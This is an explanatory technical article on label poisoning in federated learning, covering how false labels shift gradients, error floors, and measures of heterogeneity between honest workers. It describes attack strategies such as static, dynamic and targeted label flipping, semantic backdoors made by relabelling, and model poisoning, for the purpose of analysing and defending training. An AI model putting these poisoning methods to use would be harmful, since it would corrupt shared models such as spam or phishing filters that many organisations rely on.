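# Label poisoning in federated learning: how differences between honest workers' data set the error that training cannot remove

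## How many workers train one model, and how the result is judged

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many separate owners keep to themselves. Each participant, or *worker*, is a device or an organisation that uses its own data to compute a correction to the model. It sends the correction to a central server, which combines the workers' corrections and updates the model. In label poisoning, some workers hold training examples with false labels, such as spam emails marked as legitimate, and their corrections push the model towards wrong answers. This leaves an error that further training does not remove.

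*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method, which was developed at Google for phones. What people type and photograph is good training data for a keyboard or a photo app, but they have obvious reasons not to share it. Google later used the method to train next-word prediction, emoji suggestion and smart replies for Android. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple built its own system for Siri's speech recognition and the QuickType keyboard, and that groups of hospitals and banks now train shared models on medical records and financial data.

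### One round of training

Here, a model is a list of numbers x, its parameters. A spam filter uses them to compute the probability that an email is spam. The *loss* on one email measures how badly that probability fits the email's label. It is near zero if the model gave the correct label a high probability, and large if it gave that label a very low one. Worker i's loss, fᵢ(x), is the average loss over all of its emails. The *gradient* of this loss, ∇fᵢ(x), is a list with one number per parameter, showing how steeply the loss rises as that parameter increases. Moving the parameters a small step in the opposite direction therefore lowers the loss.

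The main analysis of label poisoning comes from Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*. One round of training in their version goes like this:

1. The server sends the current parameters xₜ to all the workers.
2. Each worker picks one of its samples at random and computes the gradient of the loss on that sample alone. This *stochastic gradient*, gᵢ, matches the worker's full gradient on average, though any single draw can be well off.
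3. Each worker folds the new gradient into a running average, its *momentum*, and sends the result to the server: mᵢ ← (1 − α)·mᵢ + α·gᵢ.
4. The server combines the messages and takes a step of size γ against the result: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ·(combined message).

The coefficient α lies between 0 and 1. Peng and colleagues set it to 0.1 in their experiments, so each message is nine-tenths old average and one-tenth new gradient. When α is 1, the message contains only the new gradient, and the procedure becomes ordinary stochastic gradient descent. If every worker also uses all its samples at each step, there is no sampling noise and the procedure is plain gradient descent. Sampling noise spreads out the honest messages, which can make a false one harder to detect, and momentum reduces that noise.

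The rule in step 4 is the *aggregator*. The simplest is the mean aggregator, which averages the messages. A *robust aggregator* limits the influence of messages that are far from the rest. Common examples in this literature are trimmed mean, FABA and centered clipping.

Deployed systems are more complicated than this loop. McMahan and colleagues treated the one-gradient-per-round version as a baseline and preferred federated averaging, in which each worker takes many steps on its own data before reporting back. Federated averaging needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication. Their server also contacts only a random fraction of the workers in each round and gives more weight to those with more data. Peng and colleagues assume that every worker takes part in every round and that all have the same number of samples. Their theorems therefore do not directly cover a phone keyboard model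 trained by federated averaging, although the basic mechanism is the same.

### Why the data differ, and why the server cannot look

A phone's data reflect one person's habits, so no phone holds a fair sample of everyone's. Organisations differ at least as much. Thapa, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Federated Learning in Phishing Email Detection*, studied a filter for phishing, the kind of fraudulent email that tricks people into giving up passwords or bank details. Companies are loath to share their mail for this purpose. It contains commercial secrets, and privacy rules such as Europe's GDPR and the American health-data law HIPAA make central storage risky even with users' permission. In one experiment five collections of email stood in for five organisations:

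| Worker's collection | Phishing | Legitimate | Some frequent words |
|---|---|---|---|
| IWSPA-AP, from a research competition | 1,132 | 9,174 | account, PayPal, president |
| Nazario, a personal collection | 8,890 | 0 | PayPal, eBay, bank |
| Enron, mail of the energy company's staff | 0 | 4,279 | power, energy |
| CSIRO, reported by staff of the Australian agency | 309 | 0 | parcel, invitation, webinar |
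| Phishbowl, published by Cornell University | 132 | 0 | password, Cornell, upgrade |

The Enron worker has no phishing emails, so every gradient it computes pushes the filter towards calling mail legitimate. The Nazario worker's gradients push the other way, even though both workers' labels are correct. When Thapa and colleagues instead spread the three largest collections evenly over five workers, a filter built on the language model BERT reached 96.1% accuracy, compared with 96.2% when all the mail was in one place. With one collection per worker, each locally trained copy still scored 97% or more on its own worker's mail, but the combined model's accuracy varied widely from round to round.

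*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* (Nguyen, Bettinelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two causes of disagreement between workers' messages. One is the noise within a worker that comes from computing a gradient on a few samples at a time. The other is *heterogeneity*, the difference between one worker's data and another's. Momentum smooths the noise but does not reduce heterogeneity, because the full gradients of the Enron and Nazario workers, which have no such noise, still point in different directions.

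A server that could read the workers' examples could check their labels, but federated learning is designed to prevent this. Under the standard definition, which came out of a Google workshop in 2019 and which *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024) restates, raw data stay with their owner and only updates are sent. *SoK* (2025), a survey of data minimisation, points out that a server can sometimes reconstruct whole training examples from these updates. Operators have responded by hiding even more. Google's older system used cryptography to limit what the server could observe of the uploads. Its newer one, which Daly and colleagues describe, no longer computes gradients on the phone. Instead, phones upload encrypted training data, which only programs published in advance can process, inside protected hardware that the operator cannot see into. The computation has moved off the phone, but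 the operator still cannot read the examples to check their labels.

### The two threats and the honest objective

A poisoned worker follows the training procedure exactly but computes its gradients from wrong labels. Peng and colleagues describe hackers inside a large organisation's email system who mark spam as "non-spam" while the filter is training. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds the example of social network users who mark harmful posts as safe. In model poisoning, also known as a Byzantine attack, a worker ignores the procedure and can send the server any message.

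A poisoned worker can look ordinary to the server. Suppose the Nazario worker had marked all its phishing mail as legitimate. Its messages would then push the filter in the same general direction as those of the Enron worker, which is honest. The server does not know which workers are poisoned, or how many.

Training needs a target all the same, and the analysis sets one that the server cannot compute. The *honest objective* is the average loss over the honest workers only:

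f(x) = (1/R) · Σ fᵢ(x), where the sum runs over the R honest workers.

A poisoned worker's data drop out of this target completely, including any samples whose labels happen to be right.

Six symbols carry the rest of the theory.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| W | number of workers |
| R | number of honest workers |
| δ | poisoned fraction, 1 − R/W |
| ξ | heterogeneity: the largest distance ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖ between an honest worker's gradient and the honest average |
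| A | disturbance: the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average |
| ρ | contraction constant of a robust aggregator: its output lies within ρ times the honest messages' largest distance from their own average |

The double bars denote a vector's length. Both ξ and A are worst cases over all workers of the relevant kind and all parameter settings. No finite A covers a worker that can send anything, so results that rely on A do not cover model poisoning.

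### What it means for an error not to vanish

For neural networks, it is generally out of reach to prove that training finds the parameters with the lowest honest loss, because the loss has many local minima and finding the lowest can be computationally intractable. Theorists settle for a *stationary point*, a setting of the parameters where the gradient is zero, so no small move reduces the loss to first order. A stationary point may be the best solution, a mediocre local minimum, or a saddle point, where the loss rises in some directions and falls in others. In simpler models with a bowl-shaped (convex) loss, such as softmax regression, every stationary point is a global minimum. The squared length of the honest gradient, ‖∇f(x)‖², measures how far training is from a stationary point.

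The choice also suits the mathematics. Assume that the gradient of f never changes by more than L times the distance moved, a condition known as smoothness. A step of size γ ≤ 1/L against the true honest gradient then lowers f by at least (γ/2)·‖∇f(xₜ)‖². The loss starts at f(x₀) and cannot fall below some lowest value f*, so the drops cannot add up to more than the difference. Over T rounds this gives

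average of ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2·(f(x₀) − f*) / (γT).

Run the training ten times as long and the bound shrinks tenfold. Now let the server's combined message miss the honest gradient by a distance of up to b in every round, because some of the workers are poisoned. The same calculation gives

average of ‖∇f(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2·(f(x₀) − f*) / (γT) + b².

The new term, the *error floor*, does not contain T, so more training does not lower it. Sampling noise adds further terms to the formula, but in the bounds that Peng and colleagues prove for momentum, those terms shrink toward zero as T grows.

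A one-parameter example shows how the floor arises. Nine honest workers each have the loss ½(x − 1)², which is lowest at x = 1. One poisoned worker has the loss ½(x + 1)², which is lowest at x = −1. The honest gradient is x − 1, the poisoned one is x + 1, and the plain average of all ten is x − 0.8. Training therefore settles at x = 0.8, however many rounds it runs. The honest gradient at that point is −0.2, and its square is 0.04. In the notation above, W = 10, R = 9, δ = 0.1 and A = 2. The honest workers agree perfectly, so ξ = 0, and a server that discarded the one message that differed from the rest would have reached x = 1. When honest workers disagree, as the five email collections do, that rule can discard an honest worker's message, such as the one from the worker holding the Enron emails.

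These bounds apply to an average over all rounds. They guarantee that the model from a randomly chosen round does well in expectation, which is weaker than a guarantee about the final model.

### Gradient norm and accuracy

Experiments mostly report *test accuracy* instead, the share of new examples that the trained model labels correctly. The squared gradient norm can change for trivial reasons that don't affect accuracy. For example, multiplying every loss by ten makes the squared norm a hundred times larger but leaves the model's answers the same.

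In practice, the gradient norm can rise during training. *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training* (Defazio, 2025) shows a language model of 120 million parameters whose gradient norm more than doubles late in training. It attributes the rise to an interaction between the learning-rate schedule and two standard training techniques, weight decay and normalisation layers. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports rising norms for most optimizers under two common schedules. Engineers compute the norm they log in such runs from small batches of data, so it contains considerable sampling noise and isn't quite the quantity in the theorems. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the small image collections that Peng and colleagues use, however, Defazio notes that the logged norm often shrinks to nearly zero.

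Experiments also cast doubt on whether neural networks train in the way the descent argument describes. If they did, the gradient after a step should still point, on average, against that step. Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024) measured this in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning* and found the opposite in almost every deep-learning run, although the loss kept falling. The inequality remains true wherever its assumptions hold, but it is a poor description of how large networks make progress.

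Label poisoning can leave the honest objective covering less than the test set does. In the most uneven experiment of Peng and colleagues, each of ten workers holds images of a different handwritten digit, and one worker is poisoned. The honest objective then covers nine digits, while the MNIST test set contains all ten. Even a model that minimised the honest objective perfectly would lose accuracy on the tenth digit, because it would have had no correctly labelled examples of it. Proving that one aggregator has a lower error floor than another therefore does not prove that it yields the more accurate model.

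## What label poisoning is and how it changes the gradients

Peng and colleagues, in the 2025 journal version of their paper, define a poisoned worker as one that differs from an honest worker only in its labels, any fraction of which may be wrong. Its features, such as the pixels of an image or the words of an email, are unchanged, and its loss function has the same form as every other worker's. The poisoned worker also follows the training procedure exactly, so anything misleading in its message comes from the labels.

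The definition of label poisoning applies regardless of intent, skill or knowledge. It can cover an attacker who has studied every other worker's data or a clerk who misread the instructions.

### Rules for choosing the false labels

In the digit experiments of Peng and colleagues, the simplest rule for replacing labels changes digit b to 9 − b, so a 0 becomes a 9 and a 3 becomes a 6. No digit keeps its own label, because the number of digits is even. *Back to the Drawing Board* (2021), a study of how much damage poisoning could do to deployed systems, calls this *static* flipping. The attacker flips the labels once, before training starts, and doesn't need to know anything about the model.

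An attacker may want to cause only one kind of mistake. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues (2020) had each malicious worker relabel all of its images of a source class as a target class, for example airplanes as birds. *GShield* (2025), which proposes a defence, describes the same attack and adds that the attacker usually wants to leave the model's overall performance more or less intact. In one of Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments, 40% of the workers labelled dogs as cats. The final model recognised none of the dogs in the test set, but its accuracy over all ten classes fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, so an operator who watched overall accuracy might not have noticed the attack.

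*Dynamic* flipping replaces each label with the class to which the model gives the lowest probability. In *Back to the Drawing Board*, the attacker has to estimate this class using a stand-in model trained on the data it has. Peng and colleagues let the poisoned worker use the real model, which the server already sends out every round, so the worker's false labels can change during training.

El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, gave the attacker even more power. It can read the model's parameters and the other users' data, and before each pass through the data it picks the flips that turn the total gradient furthest from the honest direction. In a two-class problem, flipping 0.1% of the labels at each step cut accuracy by about 6%. This is a borderline case of label poisoning because the worker's labels can change during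 training. The bounds derived below still cover it, because they hold for every labelling and each message the worker sends is the correct gradient for *some* labelling of clean features.

*A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes another rule, which chooses as the target the class whose label produces the smallest gradient. The rationale is that a model learns to confuse two classes more easily if their features are already similar. In softmax regression, this rule is nearly the opposite of dynamic flipping.

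### Mistakes, conventions and other attacks

Nobody calls a worker poisoned because of ordinary labelling mistakes, though the definition, read literally, covers them. Under that reading, one mislabelled email in ten thousand would make a worker poisoned and remove its 9,999 correct emails from the honest objective. In the experiments, honest workers keep the labels that came with the dataset, including any mistakes, so the honest objective includes those mistakes too.

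Sincere disagreement about labels is harder to classify. Suppose ten offices train a spam filter together. Nine label unsolicited newsletters as legitimate mail, while the tenth labels them as spam because its staff regard them as junk. The tenth office's gradients are identical to those of an attacker who relabelled the same newsletters on purpose. Whether its labels are wrong depends on a standard of correct labelling, which the definition of label poisoning assumes but does not provide.

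In the one-parameter example from earlier, the error depends on whether the tenth worker is poisoned or honest. Plain averaging settled at x = 0.8, which left a squared honest gradient of 0.04 because the tenth worker was poisoned. If that worker is honest instead, the honest objective is the average over all ten workers, its minimum is at 0.8, and averaging makes no error. A server that discarded the odd message would then stop at x = 1, with an error of 0.04. The workers send the same messages in both cases, so someone has to decide whose labels the model should fit before any of the theorems can apply.

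Other attacks are easier to distinguish from label poisoning because they change something besides labels. In *clean-label* poisoning, the attacker leaves the labels alone and subtly alters the features, such as an image's pixels. The survey *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes false labels as easier to detect than altered features, because a false label visibly does not match its sample. Seeing the mismatch requires looking at the samples, which the server in federated learning cannot do.

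A *backdoor* makes the model misbehave on special inputs. *Back to the Drawing Board* distinguishes backdoors that need the attacker to insert an artificial trigger into an input from *semantic* backdoors, which act on inputs that already have some property, such as a certain sequence of words. Teaching a model to respond to an artificial trigger normally means adding the trigger to training samples, which changes their features. A worker that creates a semantic backdoor by relabeling only the emails that already contain a certain phrase changes no features, so this backdoor is also label poisoning.

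Some attacks combine label flipping with other changes. In *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs*, Shah and Ghosh (2026) studied models that generate images of a requested class. In the plain version of their attack, malicious workers relabel images of a source class with some probability. In the stronger version, they also count each image of that class five times during training, which changes the weighting of the loss and so breaks the requirement to follow the procedure. The data-poisoning attack in *Back to the Drawing Board* can also enlarge a malicious worker's dataset with noisy copies of its samples, which have new features, before flipping their labels.

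Model poisoning changes the messages a device sends rather than its training data, so the attacker has to break into the device. A data poisoner only has to tamper with the data stored there. *Back to the Drawing Board* illustrates the effect of the extra access with the function max(x, y), whose derivative with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. A worker that computes this derivative correctly can never report a 5, whatever its data, but a model poisoner can send a 5 directly. Against plain averaging, the study's own attack multiplies its message by a factor as large as 10²⁰.

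Label poisoning is even more restricted than data poisoning. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi point out that when the features and the list of labels are fixed, the attacker can produce only a finite number of gradients at any given setting of the parameters, at most K^J for J samples and K classes. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) notes that with any poisoned data, the regularity of the loss function still constrains a worker's gradients, whereas it doesn't constrain those of a Byzantine worker. Peng and colleagues called label poisoning essentially equivalent to model poisoning in their 2024 conference paper, citing work on whether bad data can imitate any gradient attack, but dropped that remark from the journal version.

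### The gradient of a single sample

Softmax regression is the simplest model that Peng and colleagues train, and the one for which they can prove how far false labels reach. It has one parameter vector per class, x_1 to x_K, and stacked together these make up the model x. For a sample with feature vector a, the model computes a score s_k = x_k·a for each class and turns the scores into probabilities:

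p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_l), where the sum runs over all K classes.

If the sample's label is b, the loss is −log p_b. Writing out the logarithm gives

loss = −s_b + log Σ exp(s_l).

The label appears only in the term −s_b. To get the gradient, differentiate with respect to each score. The logarithm contributes p_k for every class k, and −s_b contributes −1 for the class b alone. Since the score s_k depends on x_k at the rate a, the block of the gradient that belongs to class k is

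a·(p_k − 1{b = k}),

where 1{b = k} equals 1 if k is the label and 0 otherwise. A training step goes against the gradient. It therefore pulls the labelled class's parameter vector towards a and pushes every other class's vector away from a, most strongly for the classes to which the model gave a high probability.

Now change the label from b to another class c and subtract the old gradient from the new one. The probabilities cancel. Block b changes by +a, block c changes by −a, and the other blocks stay as they were. The length of the whole change is

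√(‖a‖² + ‖a‖²) = √2·‖a‖.

This expression contains no parameters, so a flipped label shifts the gradient by the same vector throughout training. The shift is constant because changing the label adds a linear function of the parameters, (x_b − x_c)·a, to the loss. In softmax regression, a worker with false labels therefore minimises the loss on its correct labels plus a linear term. Static flipping keeps this term the same in every round, whereas dynamic flipping can change it each round.

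False labels leave the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, unchanged because the label affects only a linear term in the loss. The Hessian's block for classes k and l is p_k·(1{k = l} − p_l)·aaᵀ, which does not depend on the label b. In their 2026 paper on training without a server, Peng and colleagues use this to show that poisoned losses satisfy the same kind of smoothness condition as honest ones.

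The gradient of one sample also has a maximum length of 2‖a‖, whichever label the sample carries, as Peng and colleagues prove. The factors p_k − 1{b = k} are p_b − 1 for the labelled class and p_k for each of the others. Their absolute values add up to 2·(1 − p_b), which is at most 2, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed the square of that total. *FairMean* (Zheng, Zhang and Liu, 2026), a method for treating workers more evenly under label poisoning, uses a sharper limit of √2·‖a‖. This limit holds because the labelled class's squared factor is (1 − p_b)² and the other squared factors add up to at most the same amount, so the sum of all the squares is at most 2.

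In softmax regression, a poisoned worker can never send a message longer than √2 times its longest feature vector. This is also true with momentum, because the message is then a weighted average of gradients that are each within this limit.

### An example with three classes

Suppose a filter sorts email into legitimate, spam and phishing. One phishing email contains the word "account" three times and "password" four times, so its feature vector is a = (3, 4), which has length 5. The current model assigns this email a probability of 0.1 for legitimate, 0.2 for spam and 0.7 for phishing.

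| Block of the gradient | True label, phishing | False label, legitimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | (0.3, 0.4) | (−2.7, −3.6) | (−3, −4) |
| Spam | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 0) |
| Phishing | (−0.9, −1.2) | (2.1, 2.8) | (3, 4) |
| **Length of all three** | 1.87 | 5.79 | 7.07 |

The change has length √2 × 5 ≈ 7.07. With the false label, a training step raises the email's "legitimate" score and lowers its "phishing" score.

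The length of the change stays the same during training, but the lengths of the two gradients do not. Before training, when all three classes have probability 1/3, the gradient has length 4.08 with either label. Late in training, suppose the model assigns probability 0.99 to phishing and splits the rest evenly between the other two classes. The gradient then has length 0.06 with the true label and 7.02 with the false one. As the model learns to classify the samples correctly, the gradients from correctly labelled samples shrink and those from falsely labelled samples grow. Training settles where the two sets of gradients cancel, which is generally not where the honest loss is lowest.

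The rules for choosing false labels differ in how long they make each sample's gradient. The exact length is ‖a‖·√(1 − 2p_b + Σp_k²), and the label affects it only through p_b, the probability that the model gives to that label. A less likely label therefore always produces a longer gradient. In the example, relabelling the email as spam, which has probability 0.2, gives a length of 5.34, against 5.79 for "legitimate". Dynamic flipping makes each sample's gradient as long as a false label can make it, while the rule that minimises the gradient picks the most likely wrong class, here spam.

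### The disturbance and its bound

The effect of label poisoning on training depends on the disturbance A, which is the largest value of ‖∇f̃ᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖ over all poisoned workers i and parameter settings x, where f̃ᵢ is the loss that worker i computes from its false labels.

Peng and colleagues prove that in softmax regression with non-negative features,

A ≤ 2√K · max ‖āᵢ‖,

where āᵢ is the average of worker i's feature vectors and the maximum runs over all workers, honest and poisoned.

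The proof bounds each block separately. Block k of a worker's gradient is the average of a·(p_k − 1{b = k}) over its samples, and the factor in brackets always lies between −1 and 1. If no feature is negative, each entry of the block is therefore at most as large, in absolute value, as the same entry of āᵢ, so the block's norm is at most ‖āᵢ‖. With K blocks, the norm of the worker's gradient is at most √K·‖āᵢ‖, whatever its labels are. The norm of the honest average is at most the largest norm among the honest gradients, so the same kind of bound applies to it. The distance between two vectors is at most the sum of their norms, which gives the factor of 2.

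The argument works only if the features are non-negative, because positive and negative features can cancel in the average. For example, a worker might have two samples with a single feature, which is 1 for the sample of class one and −1 for the sample of class two. The average feature is zero, so the bound would require the worker's gradient to be zero. But an untrained model gives each class a probability of ½, so the two blocks of the gradient are −½ and ½.

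Pixel values are never negative, and Peng and colleagues suggest shifting the features in other tasks to make them nonnegative too. In a model with an intercept for each class, shifting doesn't change what the model can express, but it makes the average feature vectors longer and the bound weaker. Another bound holds whatever the features' signs. No sample's gradient is longer than √2·‖a‖, so A is at most 2√2 times the length of the longest single feature vector. With ten classes, the bound of Peng and colleagues is tighter than this one only if every worker's average feature vector is shorter than about 45% of that length.

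Neither bound contains the labels. A worker with one false label gets the same ceiling as a worker with nothing but false labels, so the ceiling says little about mild poisoning. Zheng and colleagues split the disturbance into two parts, which in softmax regression gives

A ≤ H + √2·q·max ‖a‖.

Here q is the largest share of labels that any poisoned worker has changed. H is the largest distance between a poisoned worker's gradient and the honest average before any relabelling. This distance comes from ordinary differences between that worker's data and the others'.

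If no label is false, q is zero and the second term vanishes, but H remains. In the uneven digit experiment, the worker chosen as poisoned holds a digit that no honest worker has, so its gradient would differ from theirs even if its labels were correct. Classifying a worker as poisoned removes its data from the honest objective, so the difference due to its data counts towards A instead of ξ. This is partly why A and ξ are of similar size when data are very uneven.

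False labels can make A smaller. Suppose every honest worker holds only legitimate emails, all with the features (4, 3), and one more worker holds only phishing emails with the features (3, 4). In an untrained three-class filter, the last worker's correct gradient is 7.02 from the honest average. If it relabels all of its phishing emails as legitimate, the distance drops to 1.15. The largest distance over all parameter settings also falls, from 14 to about 7.2. Yet the filter is now learning to let phishing emails through, which the honest objective does not measure because it contains no phishing emails. The convergence theorems need A because it describes how far a worker can pull training away from the honest workers' common goal, but it does not measure how false the labels are.

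### Regression and neural networks

The softmax bound depends on labels coming from a fixed list, but in regression the labels are numbers. Suppose workers train a model to predict house prices by minimising the squared error ½(x·a − b)², where b is the true price. The gradient is a·(x·a − b), and replacing b with a false price b′ shifts it by (b − b′)·a. As in softmax regression, the shift does not depend on the model, and the Hessian, aaᵀ, contains no label. But nothing limits the size of b′, so A is infinite. For example, a price that is wrong by a million shifts the gradient by a million times a.

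Such a worker fully meets the definition of label poisoning. If its feature vectors span the whole parameter space, it can produce any gradient by choosing its prices. Software on the workers' devices could cap the shift by rejecting absurd prices.

It would still not make A finite in general, because A is a worst case over all parameter settings. With one parameter x, the gradient grows like x for a worker whose only feature value is 1 and like 4x for a worker whose only feature value is 2. The distance between these gradients grows without limit as x does, even if every label is right, so ξ can be infinite as well. In the one-parameter example with nine honest workers, the distances between gradients stay bounded only because all ten losses have the same curvature. For regression, a finite A generally requires limits on both the labels and the parameters.

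Neural networks also use a fixed list of labels, but their scores do not depend on the parameters in the same simple way. The gradient shift from a false label depends on how sensitive the class scores are to all the parameters. Zheng and colleagues assume an upper limit Γ on this sensitivity, measured by the matrix of the scores' derivatives, for every sample and throughout a region that contains the whole training run. Under this assumption, they prove A ≤ H + √2·q·Γ, using the same cancellation of the probabilities as before. They do not prove that a given network has a moderate Γ. In a two-layer network, the scores' sensitivity to the first layer's parameters is proportional to the size of the second layer's parameters, so a single flipped label can shift the gradient by an arbitrarily large amount if the parameters are not restricted.

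The result about curvature does not hold for neural networks either. A false label changes the loss by the difference between two class scores. In a network, that difference is not linear in the parameters, so the Hessian depends on the labels.

Part of the softmax analysis still applies to the network's last layer. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi observe that if the earlier layers are held fixed, a network ending in a linear layer and a softmax is equivalent to softmax regression on the outputs of the layer before. In the image network of Peng and colleagues, those outputs come from a ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so they meet the non-negativity condition. The bound then applies to the last layer's share of the gradient at that moment. However, training keeps changing the outputs, and the proof doesn't limit how large they can grow.

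Peng and colleagues therefore measure A for whole networks during training. The values stayed bounded in their runs, but they cover only the parameter settings that those runs passed through. The theorem for plain averaging assumes a bound at every setting.

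## How differences between honest workers are measured

Honest workers' gradients also differ from their average, because the workers hold different data. Three measures of this spread are common in the theory, and they can give very different values for the same workers.

### The largest distance and the typical distance

Heterogeneity ξ takes only the largest of these distances into account. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, use the root-mean-square distance ζ instead. It is the smallest number for which

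(1/R) · Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ ζ² at every parameter setting x.

Suppose eight of nine honest workers have the loss ½x² and the ninth has the loss ½(x − 9)². Their gradients are x and x − 9, and the average gradient is x − 1. For every x, eight of the gradients are at distance 1 from the average and the ninth is at distance 8. The largest distance is ξ = 8, while the mean squared distance is ζ² = (8·1 + 64)/9 = 8, so ζ is only about 2.83.

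In general,

ζ ≤ ξ ≤ √R·ζ.

The left inequality holds because an average of squares cannot exceed the largest square, and the right one holds because the largest square cannot exceed the sum of the squares. The ratio of ξ to ζ cannot reach √R, because differences from an average sum to zero, so the other workers must be slightly off the average to balance the outlier. The largest possible ratio is √(R − 1). The example attains it, with ξ equal to 2.83 times ζ, just below √9 = 3.

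The gap between ξ and ζ widens as workers are added. If 999 of 1,000 honest workers agree perfectly and one does not, ξ is about 32 times ζ. A bound that uses ξ is then very pessimistic, because almost all the workers agree.

The two measures also lead to different definitions of a good aggregator. The contraction constant ρ measures an aggregator's error relative to the largest honest distance. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, compare the squared error with the mean squared distance and call the ratio κ. An aggregator with a given κ has ρ ≤ √κ. Peng and colleagues point out that their definition also implies the one based on κ, but only with κ ≤ R·ρ², which is a factor of R weaker.

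Sampling noise can create a large maximum even when all workers have the same data. Karimireddy and colleagues give an example with m random messages, each equal to √m with probability 1/m and zero otherwise. Each message has variance below 1, but the chance that at least one equals √m is more than 63%.

### Letting the spread grow with the gradient

In least-squares regression, ξ can be infinite, as the previous section showed, and so can ζ. In a two-worker example from Allouah and colleagues, one worker's gradient is x and the other's is always zero, so each lies |x|/2 from their average.

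Allouah and colleagues therefore replace the fixed limit with one that rises with the honest gradient. Honest workers satisfy *(G, B)-gradient dissimilarity* if, at every x,

(1/R) · Σ ‖∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²·‖∇f(x)‖².

When B = 0, this is the earlier definition and G equals ζ. In the two-worker example, the mean squared distance is x²/4, which is the square of the average gradient x/2, so G = 0 and B = 1 suffice. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) explains G as the discrepancy between the workers' minima and B as the difference in scale between their gradients.

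Most problems need both constants. For example, if one worker has feature 1 and target 1 and another has feature 2 and target 4, their gradients are x − 1 and 4x − 8. The first is zero at x = 1 and the second at x = 2. The average gradient is zero at x = 1.8, where the two gradients are 0.8 and −0.8. The inequality has to hold there, so G² must be at least 0.64. Far from that point the gradients differ by more, and B² has to cover the growth. The pair G² = 1.28 and B² = 0.72 works, but a larger B allows a smaller G, so a value of G means little unless B is reported with it.

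Allouah and colleagues also give a general recipe for G and B. Each worker's loss must be convex, with a gradient that changes by at most L_max times the distance moved, and the squared honest gradient must be at least 2μ times the amount by which the honest loss exceeds its minimum. Then G² can be twice the workers' mean squared gradient at the honest minimum, and B² can be 2·L_max/μ − 1. For the two workers above, this gives G² = 1.28 and B² = 2.2. This B² is larger than necessary, but no recipe could reduce G² by more than a factor of two, because the inequality requires G² to be at least the workers' mean squared gradient at the honest minimum.

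A uniform limit can exist but be too large to be useful. In softmax regression the gradients are bounded, so ξ and ζ are finite, but they may reflect parameter settings that training never comes near. Allouah and colleagues estimated the constants for logistic regression on MNIST with a single digit per worker, using a heuristic because tight values are hard to find. The error bound based on a uniform limit was so much larger than the one based on G and B that they called it vacuous for practical purposes.

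### How experiments make workers differ

Most experimenters divide one public dataset among simulated workers, so they can choose how much the workers' data differ. A random split makes the data differ least, but ξ is still small rather than zero because the workers' samples are not identical. The distance between a worker's gradient and the average gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√J, where J is the number of samples per worker.

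At the other extreme, each worker holds one class, as in the uneven digit experiment of Peng and colleagues. Karimireddy and colleagues instead sort the training images by label, cut them into equal pieces for the honest workers only, and let the attackers use the whole dataset. With 20 honest workers, about two hold each digit, so the honest objective covers all ten digits rather than nine.

Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, considered sorted splits somewhat unrealistic and wanted a continuous range between the extremes. They drew each worker's mix of classes at random from a *Dirichlet distribution*, which generates lists of shares that add up to one, and gave the worker images in those proportions. A single parameter, which Hsu and colleagues call α and Peng and colleagues call β, sets the skew.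 When it is very large, every worker has the same mix. As it approaches zero, each worker ends up with one class chosen at random.

At that lower limit, more than one worker can have the same digit. If ten workers each pick a digit at random, an average of about 3.5 of the ten digits go to no worker. Nguyen and colleagues describe another common procedure, which divides the images of each class among the workers separately. The first of five workers might get 15% of the images of one class, the second 52%, and the rest 10%, 20% and 3%. The workers end up with different amounts of data, whereas Hsu and colleagues gave each of their 100 workers 500 images.

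The same parameter value can produce different splits even when the procedure is the same. Hsu and colleagues multiply α by the overall class proportions, so with ten equally common classes, α = 1 gives each class a weight of 0.1. A program that uses β as the weight of each class would need β = 0.1 to produce the same split. The table shows how much this matters for ten equally common digits, ignoring chance differences between finite samples.

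| Split | Chance that two images on one worker show the same digit | Average label distance |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0 |
| Dirichlet, weight 1 per digit | 18% | 0.70 |
| Dirichlet, weight 0.1 per digit | 55% | 1.42 |
| One digit per worker | 100% | 1.80 |

The label distance in the last column comes from *Federated Visual Classification with Real-World Data Distribution* (2020). It is the sum of the absolute differences between a worker's class shares and the overall shares, averaged over workers.

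Label distance has a simple connection to ξ when the workers differ only in their class proportions. Write gₖ for the average gradient over all samples of class k, qᵢₖ for that class's share of worker i's data, and pₖ for its share of all honest data. If the honest workers hold equal amounts of data,

∇fᵢ(x) − ∇f(x) = Σ (qᵢₖ − pₖ)·gₖ(x), where the sum runs over the classes.

The length of this difference is at most worker i's label distance times the length of the longest gₖ. A more skewed split therefore raises the upper bound on ξ. The actual length also depends on the model and on how far training has progressed, which the label distance does not account for.

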